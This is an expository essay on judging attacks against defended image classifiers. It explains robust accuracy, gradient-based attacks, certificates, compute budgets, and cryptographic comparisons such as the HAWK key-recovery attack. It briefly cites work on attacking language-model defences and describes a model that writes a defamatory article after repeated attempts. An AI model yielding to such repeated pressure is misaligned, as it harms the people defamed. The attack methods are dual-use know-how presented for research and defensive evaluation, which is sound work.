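# Judging attacks on defended classifiers that need very large amounts of computation

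## What a successful attack on a classifier is, and where computation enters

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". In 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues and, independently, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that very small, carefully chosen changes to an input can make an accurate classifier go wrong. Szegedy's group named such an input an adversarial example, according to *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on provably robust networks by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026). An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a classifier mislabels it, although its true class has not changed. A defence is a change to how a classifier is trained or how it works, meant to keep its labels correct on such inputs, and researchers test defences mostly by attacking them.

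Some attacks succeed only after a very large amount of computation, and it is not obvious what to conclude from them. Two classifiers might fail on exactly the same altered pictures, but a search program might find each alteration in a second for the first classifier and need a month for the second, running on a GPU, the kind of processor that runs most neural networks. By the standard definition, the two classifiers are equally robust, yet anyone who tests both for an afternoon will report that the second is far more robust.

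Nearly all these classifiers are neural networks. The network takes in a picture as a list of numbers, computes a score for each label, and outputs the label with the highest score. The margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the wrong ones, so a positive margin means the answer is correct. Adversarial training, the best-studied defence, changes only how the network is trained. The developer repeatedly generates adversarial examples against the current network and trains it to label them correctly.

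### The budget and the worst case

An attacker free to change anything would always win. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who can shift every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey. A test therefore sets a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make, measured by a stated distance. The usual choice is the ℓ∞ ("ell-infinity") distance, which is the largest change to any single number in the picture, however many change.

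For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, the customary budget is 8/255. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted it for its public leaderboard of defended models. Image files usually store each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) allows a change of up to eight levels. An attack can change a red value of 100 to anything from 92 to 108, and can change every other colour value in the picture by up to eight levels at the same time. The budget is small enough that the true class should stay the same.

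Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right under the worst allowed change. For n test pictures xᵢ with true classes yᵢ, and a classifier f:

RA(ε) = (1/n) · Σᵢ min { 1[f(x′) = yᵢ] : ‖x′ − xᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε }

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the label is right and 0 when it is wrong. The minimum runs over every permitted version x′ of the picture, so it is 0 if the classifier mislabels even one version.

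This formula does not include computation. If a bad version exists, the picture scores zero, whether finding that version took a second or a month, so the two classifiers above have the same robust accuracy. Whether the amount of computation should count is disputed. Computation matters when someone tries to calculate the formula's value. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, and each number has up to 17 permitted levels. That makes as many as 17^3072 versions of one picture, a number with about 3,780 digits. Some methods avoid listing every version, but Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no known method is fast on every case. In practice, people therefore estimate robust accuracy.

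### What the attacker may know and do

The budget is one part of a threat model, which specifies the goals, knowledge and capabilities of the attacker that a defence is claimed to resist. The attacker may aim for any wrong label or for one particular wrong label. A white-box attacker has full access to the model's parameters, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say that attacks must stay within the defence's stated threat model. Breaking the classifier with some other kind of change may be worth publishing, but it does not break the defence, because the claimed robustness does not cover that kind of change.

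### Projected gradient descent on two pixels

Most white-box attacks are variants of projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker picks a loss, a number that rises as the classifier comes closer to a mistake. The gradient of the loss gives, for each number in the picture, how fast the loss would rise if that number went up a little. PGD then repeats one rule:

x ← Proj( x + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x) )

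The sign keeps only the direction for each pixel, up or down, and α is the step size. The projection Proj moves any pixel outside the permitted range back to the nearest permitted value.

Suppose a picture has two grey pixels, with values 100 and 150, and the budget is eight levels, so the first pixel must stay between 92 and 108 and the second between 142 and 158. The classifier's margin is m = 10 + u/4 − u²/32, where u is the change to the first pixel minus the change to the second. On the unaltered picture, u is 0 and the margin is 10, so the classifier is right. The attacker uses −m as the loss, takes steps of four levels, and starts from a random point within the permitted ranges.

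| Run | Pixels before the step | Gradient of the loss | After the signed step | After projection | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (105, 147) | (+0.25, −0.25) | (109, 143) | (108, 143) | 6.7 |
| First | (108, 143) | (+0.69, −0.69) | (112, 139) | (108, 142) | 6.0 |
| Second | (98, 151) | (−0.44, +0.44) | (94, 155) | (94, 155) | 3.5 |
| Second | (94, 155) | (−0.94, +0.94) | (90, 159) | (92, 158) | −2.0 |

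The first run gets stuck at the corner (108, 142). The gradient still points out of the square there and the projection puts the point back, so further steps would change nothing. The attacker restarts from another random point, and this time the search reaches the opposite corner, (92, 158), where the margin is negative and the label is wrong. This picture is an adversarial example. Only 3 of the 289 permitted versions fool this classifier, so a random guess would succeed about one time in a hundred. The gradient search finds one in two steps, each of which requires one gradient evaluation (one forward and one backward pass through the model).

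Real networks have thousands of input dimensions and many such dead ends. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. The clustering is decent evidence for this, though they granted that isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist.

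### Estimates from above

An evaluator who had stopped after the first run would have wrongly recorded the two-pixel picture as robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) explain in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack shows that a defence can fail, while the defender has to show that no attack works. A successful attack proves that a particular picture is not robust, but a failed attack may mean either that there was nothing to find or that the search was poor.

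The accuracy left after an attack is therefore only an upper estimate of robust accuracy. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues got 87.3% of unaltered pictures right. With the budget fixed at eight levels, better searches lowered the same model's accuracy to 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD, and 45.8% under 20 steps. On handwritten digits, with a different budget, accuracy was 93.2% under 40 steps with one start and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 starts. Instead of accuracy under attack, papers often give the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reaches its goal within its limits. If the attacker tries only pictures that the classifier first got right, accuracy under attack is clean accuracy times one minus that rate.

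Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, then built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. They ran it on 49 published models without randomness and measured lower accuracy under attack than the original papers had reported for all but one. The drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models. AutoAttack is now the standard test. The most robust CIFAR-10 model that Bunzel (2026) lists in *VanillaBench*, a comparison of defended and ordinary models, has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255, which is also only an upper bound on its accuracy under the strongest possible attack.

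An attack gives an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, and how far that bound can exceed the true value depends on the defence as well as on the effort put into the attack. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the gap between its true worst-case loss and the loss that the attack finds. They re-tested PixelDefend, a defence that had kept 75% accuracy under its original evaluation, and a stronger attack reduced its accuracy to under 10%.

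A frequent cause is gradient masking, where the defence's gradients don't point towards adversarial examples that exist. This can happen by accident. One CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein tested produced such large scores that, with the usual loss, the gradient rounded to zero for almost every pixel. An attack using that loss lowered accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while one using a loss unaffected by the scale of the scores lowered it to 41.16%.

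An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence, which often lets the attacker work around it. For defences that add fresh randomness to each run, the standard adaptation is expectation over transformation (EoT), which averages the gradient over many random draws at each step. This multiplies the computation by the number of draws. Croce and Hein used 20 draws per step, so 100 steps required 2,000 gradient evaluations.

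Even a failed adaptive attack is weak evidence that a defence works, because the attack's designer usually hopes it will fail. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used techniques already in the literature to circumvent all thirteen published defences they examined. The inventors of nearly all these defences had tested them against adaptive attacks.

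### Estimates from below

A certificate is a proof that no change within the perturbation budget alters the label the classifier gives a particular input. The share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate is a lower bound on its robust accuracy.

The two-pixel classifier can be certified without a search. Inside the permitted square, the margin changes by at most 1.25 per unit of u, and each extra level of budget lets u move by at most 2, so the margin falls by at most 2.5 per level. It starts at 10, so after a change of three levels it is still at least 2.5. Brau and colleagues describe networks built so that this kind of bound is known in advance, so a single forward pass yields a certificate.

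At four levels the bound reaches zero, and the proof no longer guarantees the right answer. But checking all the versions shows that the classifier is right at every budget up to seven levels and first fails at eight. The bound is loose because the proof assumed the steepest slope everywhere, and the real slope is gentler over most of the square. This looseness can be severe on large networks. As *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes, a verifier with loose bounds will fail to certify some inputs that are robust. A missing certificate, like a failed attack, therefore does not settle whether an input is robust.

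Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report both estimates for two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design at 8/255. One, which they trained with certification in mind, kept 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, and a verifier proved 35.84%, so its robust accuracy on those test pictures is known to within one percentage point. The other, which was adversarially trained, kept 41.99% under attack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten pictures within its limit of 1,000 seconds, and Melis and colleagues put its certified accuracy at about zero. Its robust accuracy could therefore be anywhere from roughly 0 to 42%. Most of the best-scoring defences have a gap about this wide.

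Jung and Szyller (2026) observe in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* that a single adversarial example inside the certified region refutes a certificate. One adversarial example cannot refute a statement such as "75% under AutoAttack", though, because that statement already allows for failures.

### What more computation buys

An evaluator can narrow the gap by raising the lower bound with better proofs and longer verification, or by lowering the upper bound with more computation for the attack. If the evaluator keeps every adversarial example found so far, extra steps and restarts can't raise the upper bound. How much they lower it depends on how the attacker uses them. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size tends to level off after a few iterations, and they warn against judging an attack's strength by its number of steps. The stuck run on the two-pixel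 picture is the extreme case, since more steps could not help it but a restart did.

Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of attack steps and checking that the success rate no longer rises. They write that white-box attacks with a perturbation budget of 8/255 usually level off within 100 or 1,000 steps, though they cite one case that needed a million. The check catches a search that stopped too early, but it would not necessarily expose the second classifier in the puzzle. There, the success rate could stay flat through an afternoon of searching even though all the adversarial examples still exist.

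## Deciding what the defence claimed: that no failure exists, or that failures are costly to find

Suppose a month-long search on the second classifier finds an adversarial example. Whether this breaks the defence depends on what the defender claimed. An existence claim is that no adversarial example lies within the perturbation budget. A cost claim is the weaker claim that adversarial examples may exist, but nobody can find one within a stated compute budget, which is the computation an attacker may spend (in gradient evaluations, queries, arithmetic operations, time or money). The month-long search refutes the existence claim for that picture, but it does not refute a claim that no attacker could succeed within a day.

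### What refutes each claim

For a picture x with true class y, the existence claim is a statement about pictures:

f(x′) = y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The cost claim is a statement about search methods:

P(A finds an adversarial example) ≤ δ for every attack A that spends at most B

B is the compute budget, and δ is the success rate the defender concedes. The probability is over the draw of a fresh test picture and any random choices the attacker makes. The picture has to be fresh because anyone can copy a published adversarial example without repeating the original search, however long it took.

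If no failure exists, no attack can find one, however large its computation budget B. But if no attack can find a failure within B, it follows that none exists only when B is large enough to check every permitted version of the picture, which is infeasible for CIFAR-10.

It is hard to show that every attack needs a large amount of computation. On the two-pixel picture, random guessing needs about 96 tries on average, and a defender who had tested nothing else might report that an attack takes 96 forward passes. But PGD with steps of four levels reaches an adversarial example from 198 of the 289 possible starting points, in at most four steps. Allowing for restarts, it needs about six gradient evaluations on average. Each evaluation takes a forward pass and a backward pass, and a backward pass takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes, so PGD needs the equivalent of about 18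 forward passes, less than a fifth of the reported figure. The computation measured for the attacks tested is only an upper bound on what the most efficient attack needs, just as accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

Most published claims about classifiers are claims about whether failures exist, even if the defenders don't call them existence claims. Athalye and colleagues' example of a complete claim is 90% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 against an attacker with full white-box access. Because this claim sets no limit on the attacker's steps or time, it amounts to saying that at least 90% of the test pictures have no adversarial example within the budget. An attack that fools the classifier on 15% of them refutes the claim, however much computation the attack needs.

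### The strict position

Some researchers think computation should hardly ever count in a defence's favour. Athalye and colleagues imagine two equally robust defences, one that takes an attacker one second per adversarial example and one that takes ten. They write that "the robustness has not increased" in the slower one, and that it is not meaningful to limit an attacker artificially to, say, fewer than several thousand iterations. Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary who will spend whatever time it takes to develop the best attack. In their view, there are few reasonable threat models in which an attacker can compute 100 iterations of gradient descent but not 1,000. This is hard to dispute in the white-box case, because the attacker runs a copy of the model on private hardware and the defender cannot stop the search at step 100.

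The better argument for the strict position is what happened to defenders who relied on attacks needing too much computation. In 2018 Xie and colleagues proposed a defence that resizes each picture to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels square, then places it at a random position in a frame 331 pixels square. That gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. Their strongest attack used a small fixed set of combinations and left 32.8% accuracy on the pictures the model had originally classified correctly. They dismissed an attack over more combinations as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran one with EoT, which samples combinations at each step instead of going through them all. Accuracy fell to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

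The PixelDefend paper, which proposed cleaning up a picture before classifying it, had likewise ruled out attacking the whole system, partly because gradients through the cleaning step would take too much computation. Athalye and colleagues ran the cleaning step normally on the forward pass and treated it as if it did nothing on the backward pass. This gave them a rough gradient with little computation, which they used to reduce accuracy to 9%.

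Both groups of inventors worked out how much computation one kind of attack needed and assumed that every other kind would need as much. This mistake is easy to make because the inventor of a defence has little reason to look for an attack that needs less.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) apply the strict position to defences for language models. They assume an attacker with a large amount of computation because they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. But they grant that many real mechanisms are secure only because breaking them would take more computation than current technology can deliver, and they accept this kind of security. They reject a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours. So even the strict position now allows some claims that a defence is secure because breaking it takes too much computation. The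 remaining disagreement is about how much computation is enough, and Nasr and colleagues leave a very wide gap between a day on a cluster and the difficulty of breaking a good cipher.

### The work-factor position

In classical computer security, the work factor is the effort an attacker must spend to break a system. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, want to judge language models in the same way. Real attackers have finite budgets, they argue, and choose attacks by the return on the money. The defender's goal should therefore be to make attacks expensive enough to deter realistic attackers, and perfect robustness is unnecessary. They imagine two models that someone asks to write a defamatory article. One complies immediately and the other on the tenth attempt. A test that allows ten attempts scores both as complete failures and, in their view, hides a real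 difference between them. (They go on to propose measures that take computation into account.)

The ratio here is ten to one, as in the example of one second against ten, but the two groups draw opposite conclusions from it. Which group is right depends on how many successes the attacker needs. A spammer who wants a million altered pictures needs about 12 days of GPU time at one second each, and about 116 days at ten seconds. If each picture earns a tiny fraction of a cent, the extra GPU time may turn a profit into a loss. Someone who wants to get one picture past one filter will not notice the extra nine seconds. The strict example is persuasive partly because the reader pictures one attack on one image.

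One objection is that the spammer's 116 days measures only the best attack known today. The random-resizing defence also seemed impossible to attack until somebody tried EoT. A supporter of work factors can fairly answer that accuracy under attack has the same defect, and strict evaluators still publish it. But a defender can back the claim that no failure exists with a certificate, at least for some networks and budgets. Meeting the same standard for the claim that failures take a lot of computation to find would require proving that every possible attack needs that much computation, which is much harder.

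The strict position is a good default. If a defender publishes robust accuracy without a compute budget, readers should take it as a claim that no failure exists, and the defender can't add a budget after somebody has broken the defence. But the strict position goes too far if it forbids defenders to claim openly that failures take a lot of computation to find. Making attacks need more computation helps anyone whose attackers have little of it, and a defender who promises only that should be judged only on that promise.

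### When a stated limit on computation is legitimate

Two pieces of advice from Carlini and colleagues are in tension on this point. Suppose a defender claims that a classifier resists attackers who use at most 100 gradient evaluations. An attack that uses 1,000 is outside this threat model, so under their rule on threat models it does not break the defence. Yet they also advise evaluators to keep adding iterations until the success rate stops rising, and two of them, Athalye and Carlini, had already called such limits not meaningful in 2018. Applying both pieces of advice requires a way to tell acceptable limits from unacceptable ones.

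The guidance's checklist requires that a defence motivated by security have a threat model that realistically describes some adversary. The guidance accepts one limit on resources, since its examples of black-box access include an attacker with a limited number of queries. That limit could occur in practice, because the owner of an online classifier can count queries and close an account. But nobody can count the steps an attacker runs on a private copy, so a limit of 100 gradient evaluations is almost never realistic.

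The perturbation budget keeps the true class of the picture the same, and without it we couldn't tell which answers are mistakes. Removing a limit on computation doesn't change which answers are mistakes, but it lets an attack find more of them. A defender might object that the perturbation budget is artificial too, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that such budgets are highly limited and don't match real threats well. But they argue that a model that fails under small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats, so a failure within the budget is informative. In contrast, a defence's success against an attack of 100 steps is poor evidence that it would withstand 1,000 steps.

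A limit on computation is legitimate if the defender declares it in advance, gives it as a number and ties it to a real attacker. Without an advance declaration, a defender could wait for the first successful attack and set the limit just below the computation it used. The limit must be a number because a claim that nobody can test is worthless. The claim "computationally impossible" contained no figure, so critics could refute it only by carrying out the attack it ruled out. The limit also protects nobody unless there is a real attacker who could use that much computation but not much more.

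A claim of the right form might read: "With full white-box access and at most one million gradient evaluations per picture, no attacker can change the label of more than 5% of test pictures at a budget of 8/255." An attack that changes the label of 20% of test pictures refutes this claim if it uses 100,000 evaluations per picture, but not if it uses ten million. The second result would still give readers reason to trust the claim less, since making that attack ten times more efficient would be enough to refute it. The defender would also need to explain why the limit is one million, for instance because a larger search would cost more than a spammer earns from a picture.

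### What the research is for

Carlini and colleagues list three common reasons for studying robustness: to defend a system against people who will attack it, to test how reliable a system is in the worst case, and to measure how far machines are from human abilities. They argue that all three require considering an infinitely thorough adversary, because each requires a sense of the system's greatest vulnerability. But an attack that needs a very large amount of computation means something different in each case.

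If the purpose is security, the user usually cares about the claim that failures are costly to find. Carlini and colleagues give the examples of a malware author who wants a detector to pass a malicious file and an advertiser who wants to get past an ad-blocker. Both want to make money, so an attack that costs more than it earns is no threat to the person running the filter. The evaluator should still search without an artificial limit, because the only way to learn the cost of an attack is to look for the cheapest one. The evaluator should then report that cost, because a bare statement that the defence failed leaves out what the user needs. Carlini and colleagues expect an evaluation of a spam filter whose attackers cannot see the model to look very different from a worst-case test of a self-driving car.

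Reliability differs because there is no attacker, and the search is only a way to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, but a directed search might find it. If a strong attack finds no failure, that is good evidence that no accidental disturbance will cause one. If the attack succeeds, we no longer have that evidence for the picture it attacked, even if the search took a month.

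The length of the search also doesn't show how often the failure will happen by accident. Gradient masking can hide a failure that random noise regularly causes, and a gradient search can take seconds to find a failure so rare that it would never happen by chance. When an attack succeeds using a lot of computation, the sensible next step is to sample random changes of the kind that will occur in use and count how many cause the mistake.

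When a classifier is being compared with humans, an attack that needs a lot of computation counts almost as much as one that needs little. If people still see a truck in the altered picture and the classifier answers "cat", the two differ, however long it took to find the picture. The comparison is lopsided, though, because nobody can run gradient descent on a person, so the classifier has gone through millions of directed trials and the human through none. Carlini and colleagues also mention evidence that some adversarial examples can fool people who see a picture only briefly. The attack therefore shows that the classifier makes mistakes people do not make on the same pictures, but it cannot show that people would withstand an equally thorough search.

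### How cryptographers count a break

For decades, cryptographers have made claims about how much computation an attack needs. An attacker can break almost any cipher by trying every key, so designers promise only that no much faster attack exists. AES-128, the most widely used cipher, has 2^128 possible keys, so cryptographers say it has 128 bits of security. By convention, they count any attack faster than exhaustive search as a break, even if nobody could ever carry it out. Formal definitions of security make the same kind of claim. As Nasr and colleagues note, they typically cover all attackers who satisfy some computational assumption, such as running time that grows only polynomially.

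The convention is useful because a faster attack proves the designers' number wrong and exposes structure in the design that they had missed and that others may exploit further. Cryptographers attack weakened versions of a cipher for the same reason. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported a faster attack on a version of AES-128 with seven of its ten rounds. The attacker would need the target to encrypt about 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing. Anthropic calls this "completely impractical" but still presents the attack as an advance, because it helps to show how much safety margin the full ten rounds have.

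The same announcement included an attack on HAWK, which had much greater consequences. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, and its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers. In May 2026 the US standards agency NIST had named it one of nine candidates in the third round of a competition for new signature standards (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*). HAWK hides its secret key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with 1,024 or 2,048 dimensions at the two proposed key sizes. To recover the key, an attacker has to find the shortest steps between points in smaller lattices, and the work grows exponentially with the dimension of those lattices.

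*HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) describes the attack, which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview largely discovered. The attack uses a symmetry of the lattice that nobody had exploited before. For HAWK-512, the smaller key size, it cuts the dimension of the hardest subproblem from 452 to 257. The amounts of computation below are measured in gates, which are elementary logic operations.

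| Key size | Designers' estimate | New attack, proven method | New attack, heuristic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | about 2^81 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | about 2^147 |

Anthropic describes the result as "effectively cutting its key strength in half". The heuristic figures support this, but the proven reductions are smaller, at 28% fewer bits for HAWK-512 and 37% fewer for HAWK-1024. Straznickas and Weis recovered keys only for HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had published as a target for attackers. The recovery took a few hours on a 96-core server. They did not attempt HAWK-512, and Anthropic states that the larger keys remain impractical to attack.

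The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. The Hacker News (2026) reports that they confirmed the attack and concluded that straightforward repairs, such as doubling the parameters, would make the scheme uncompetitive. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, gives the same reason in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). He says HAWK was not completely broken and could still be used securely, but no longer efficiently enough to compete. Anthropic and the designers agree that HAWK was withdrawn because it could not provide the claimed security at its proposed size, and that nobody had forged a signature with a full-size key.

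So an attack can refute a claim about how much computation an attack needs and still need far too much to run. The attack on HAWK did this because HAWK's designers had published a specific number. If they had promised only that forging a signature would be "very hard", an attack needing 2^108 gates would not have contradicted them. Inventors of classifier defences rarely give such a number, so critics can refute only the claim that no failure exists.

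The convention's comparison with the designer's own figure carries over to classifiers, but its comparison with exhaustive search does not. A CIFAR-10 picture has up to about 2^12,557 permitted versions, and every attack that has ever finished took far less computation than checking them all. Judged against exhaustive search, every successful attack would therefore count as a break, and calling an attack a break would not indicate how much computation it needed.

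Cryptographers also have a remedy that classifier defenders seem to lack. The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) points out that doubling HAWK's key size could in theory repair it, because the attack still takes exponential time. Defenders of classifiers have tried to get a similar effect from randomness, but Carlini and colleagues warn that an exponentially large number of random choices may not make an attack exponentially harder, because an adversarial example that works for a moderate number of the choices often works for the rest. The random-resizing defence, which has 12,528 combinations, is an example.

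### Whether attacks get cheaper

Supporters of the strict position also argue against relying on the amount of computation an attack needs, because attacks improve. An amount that protects the user today may not do so next year. HAWK is a good example. A year earlier, van Gent and Pulles had shown in *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key* that anyone who knew an extra symmetry of the lattice could halve the scheme's security bits. Nobody knew one at the time. According to Leiden University, a human researcher reached results similar to the AI model's within days of it. On 30 July, Mureau and Pellet-Mary (2026) submitted *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* to the cryptology archive, which improves on an earlier limit for the size of the subproblems an attacker must solve.

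Inventing attacks is also getting cheaper. Anthropic estimates that the whole HAWK discovery took about 60 hours and $100,000 of model use, and the person guiding the model was not an expert on lattices.

*On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026), a talk on the summer's results, gives the most drastic example. A research institute had published challenge keys for a family of ciphers built on error-correcting codes, and had labelled each key with the amount of computation needed to break it by brute force. When the contest closed in May 2024, the hardest key anyone had broken was labelled 83 bits. In 2026 Saarinen broke one labelled 252 bits in just over six minutes on a laptop, using a method found through AI experiments. The method works on unusually favourable parameters and does not threaten the standard version of the cipher. Still, the label accurately measured the computation needed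 for one attack but gave no indication of how much the best attack would need.

Announced improvements also fail. In June 2026 four researchers conjectured that an attacker could recover HAWK keys in polynomial time, which would have been far worse for the scheme than the attack that sank it. Saarinen implemented much of the method with AI help in two days. In a toy version with dimension 8, the step being tested succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials, and at dimension 16 it succeeded in none of 51. A quantity that governs the number of attempts had grown from 242 to 87,330, so the method was not polynomial. Some targets also resist attack for a long time. The new attack on seven-round AES is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, a gain of only eight to ten bits, and Cryptography Engineering dates the previous work to 2013.

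For classifiers, black-box attacks have the clearest history, with effort measured in queries. ZOO, an attack from 2017, estimates the gradient numerically from changes in the scores. Doing this in full for a CIFAR-10 picture, by nudging each of the 3,072 numbers up and then down, would take 6,144 queries before the first step. The Boundary Attack, from the same year, used only labels and needed many more queries than white-box attacks. NES, designed for a limited number of queries, followed in 2018, and then a version that reused prior information. Even so, Carlini and colleagues wrote in early 2019 that attacks with over 100,000 queries were not unusual. A year later, Croce and Hein included a black-box method called Square Attack in AutoAttack and gave it 5,000 queries per picture. It makes random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, without estimating a gradient.

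The drop from 100,000 to 5,000 is a factor of twenty in about a year, but the two figures are not strictly comparable. Square Attack sees the model's scores, while some of the more demanding attacks saw only labels, and Croce and Hein chose 5,000 as a cap, which does not guarantee success on a defended model. The downward trend is still clear enough, and it came from better ideas rather than faster machines. A defender who projects only hardware prices will therefore underestimate how quickly an attack can get cheaper.

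Cost claims are still legitimate, but they need a large margin. The proven attack on HAWK-512 reduced its security by 42 bits, a factor of more than four trillion, and the remaining computation was still out of practical reach. A classifier whose adversarial examples take a month of GPU time to find has a far smaller margin, because an attack a thousand times faster would find them in about 45 minutes.

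## Counting what the attack cost

The choice of unit for a compute budget matters a lot, because the same attack can look enormous when measured in gradient evaluations and trivial when measured in dollars.

### What each unit leaves out

Gradient evaluations are easy to count, since the attacker sets the number in advance and the number does not depend on the hardware. But one gradient evaluation on a large network can take thousands of times as much arithmetic as one on a small network. The count is therefore a good way to compare attacks only when they target the same model.

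Counting queries suits black-box attacks, but it leaves out the computation the attacker does between queries. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a query. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing attacks on language models, defines the query count as the number of forward passes through the model. Ehghaghi and colleagues count each round of an attack as one query, even when the round includes 128 extra forward passes.

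FLOPs, the individual additions and multiplications, take the size of the model into account. They also let an evaluator add up different kinds of computation, such as a gradient step on one model and a call to another. Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer FLOPs to running time because the choice of GPU and the way a program batches its work can change running time by orders of magnitude while the arithmetic stays the same. The researchers concede that FLOPs don't account for memory bandwidth, delays or how much of the work can run in parallel. A thousand passes take an attacker much longer if they have to run one after another than if they can run side by side.

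Wall-clock time includes the waiting, but it makes slow models look robust. Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024), in *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*, trained ResNets (a common family of image classifiers) with 18 to 152 layers and modelled how long an attack took to fool each one. Deeper networks lasted slightly longer, mostly because they took longer to compute each prediction. A developer could therefore make a classifier look more robust by adding a pause before every answer, but an attacker with a private copy would delete the pause.

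Money is the measure closest to what an attacker decides about. Meyers and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the hardware's price per unit of time by the time per sample and the number of samples. Prices change over time and differ between sellers, so a cost in dollars needs a date and a source for the price. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of completed rentals of the H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, was $2.74 per hour in mid-October, 4.6% higher than 30 days earlier, while the median advertised price was $3.53.

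None of these units includes the hours experts spend inventing the attack and getting it to work. Those hours are often the largest part of what a new attack requires, and hardly anyone records them.

### The product formula

For a white-box attack on one picture, most of the computation comes from four numbers multiplied together:

C = K × S × R × D

The attack's total computation is K × S × R × D, where K is the computation needed for one pass through the model, S the number of steps, R the number of restarts and D the number of random draws per step. For a defence without randomness, D is 1. Ordinary settings of 100 steps, 10 restarts and 20 draws require 20,000 passes.

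Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues used this formula to set the budget for attacks on their own defence in *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). The defence cuts a CIFAR-10 picture into small overlapping patches and compares each patch with 500 learned patterns. It takes the 50 strongest matches, drops each with 95% probability, and keeps only the signs of the remaining matches that are large enough. A second network, the decoder, converts the result back to the size of the picture, and an ordinary classifier then labels it.

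Both parts of the defence increase the computation an attack needs. The random dropping forces the attacker to use EoT, and the decoder has so many filters that a backward pass takes 5.4 times as much computation as on the adversarially trained models that Bakiskan and colleagues used for comparison. They attacked those models with 100 steps and 50 restarts, or 5,000 passes. For their own defence they chose 20 steps, 1 restart and 40 draws, or 800 passes, which take as much computation as 4,320 passes on the comparison models. They describe the two amounts of computation as roughly the same.

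Allowing the same amount of computation against each defence is reasonable for comparing what two defences withstand, but it is a bad rule for estimating robust accuracy, because the attack gets fewer passes against a defence whose passes take more computation. If the decoder had been another ten times slower, the rule would have allowed only 80 passes.

Bakiskan and colleagues did check whether the short search had flattered their defence. They raised each setting in turn and left the others alone.

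| Setting | Steps × restarts × draws | Passes | Equivalent in ordinary passes | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 20 × 1 × 40 | 800 | 4,320 | 39.53% |
| More steps | 100 × 1 × 40 | 4,000 | 21,600 | 38.93% |
| More draws | 20 × 1 × 100 | 2,000 | 10,800 | 39.25% |
| More restarts | 20 × 10 × 40 | 8,000 | 43,200 | 39.38% |

Ten times the computation improved the attack by 0.15 percentage points, and the best of the three increases improved it by 0.60. This is fair evidence that the default settings had already achieved nearly everything this particular attack could, although nobody tested all three increases together, which would have taken 100,000 passes.

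Changing the attack method made far more difference. When Bakiskan and colleagues attacked the defence directly with the default settings, 61.28% accuracy remained. The 39.53% figure came from attacking a substitute with a differently trained decoder, then testing the resulting images on the real defence. This lowered accuracy by almost 22 points more with the same number of passes. The formula probably overstates the computation needed for the substitute attack, because the strongest version of that attack skips the encoder and decoder on the backward pass.

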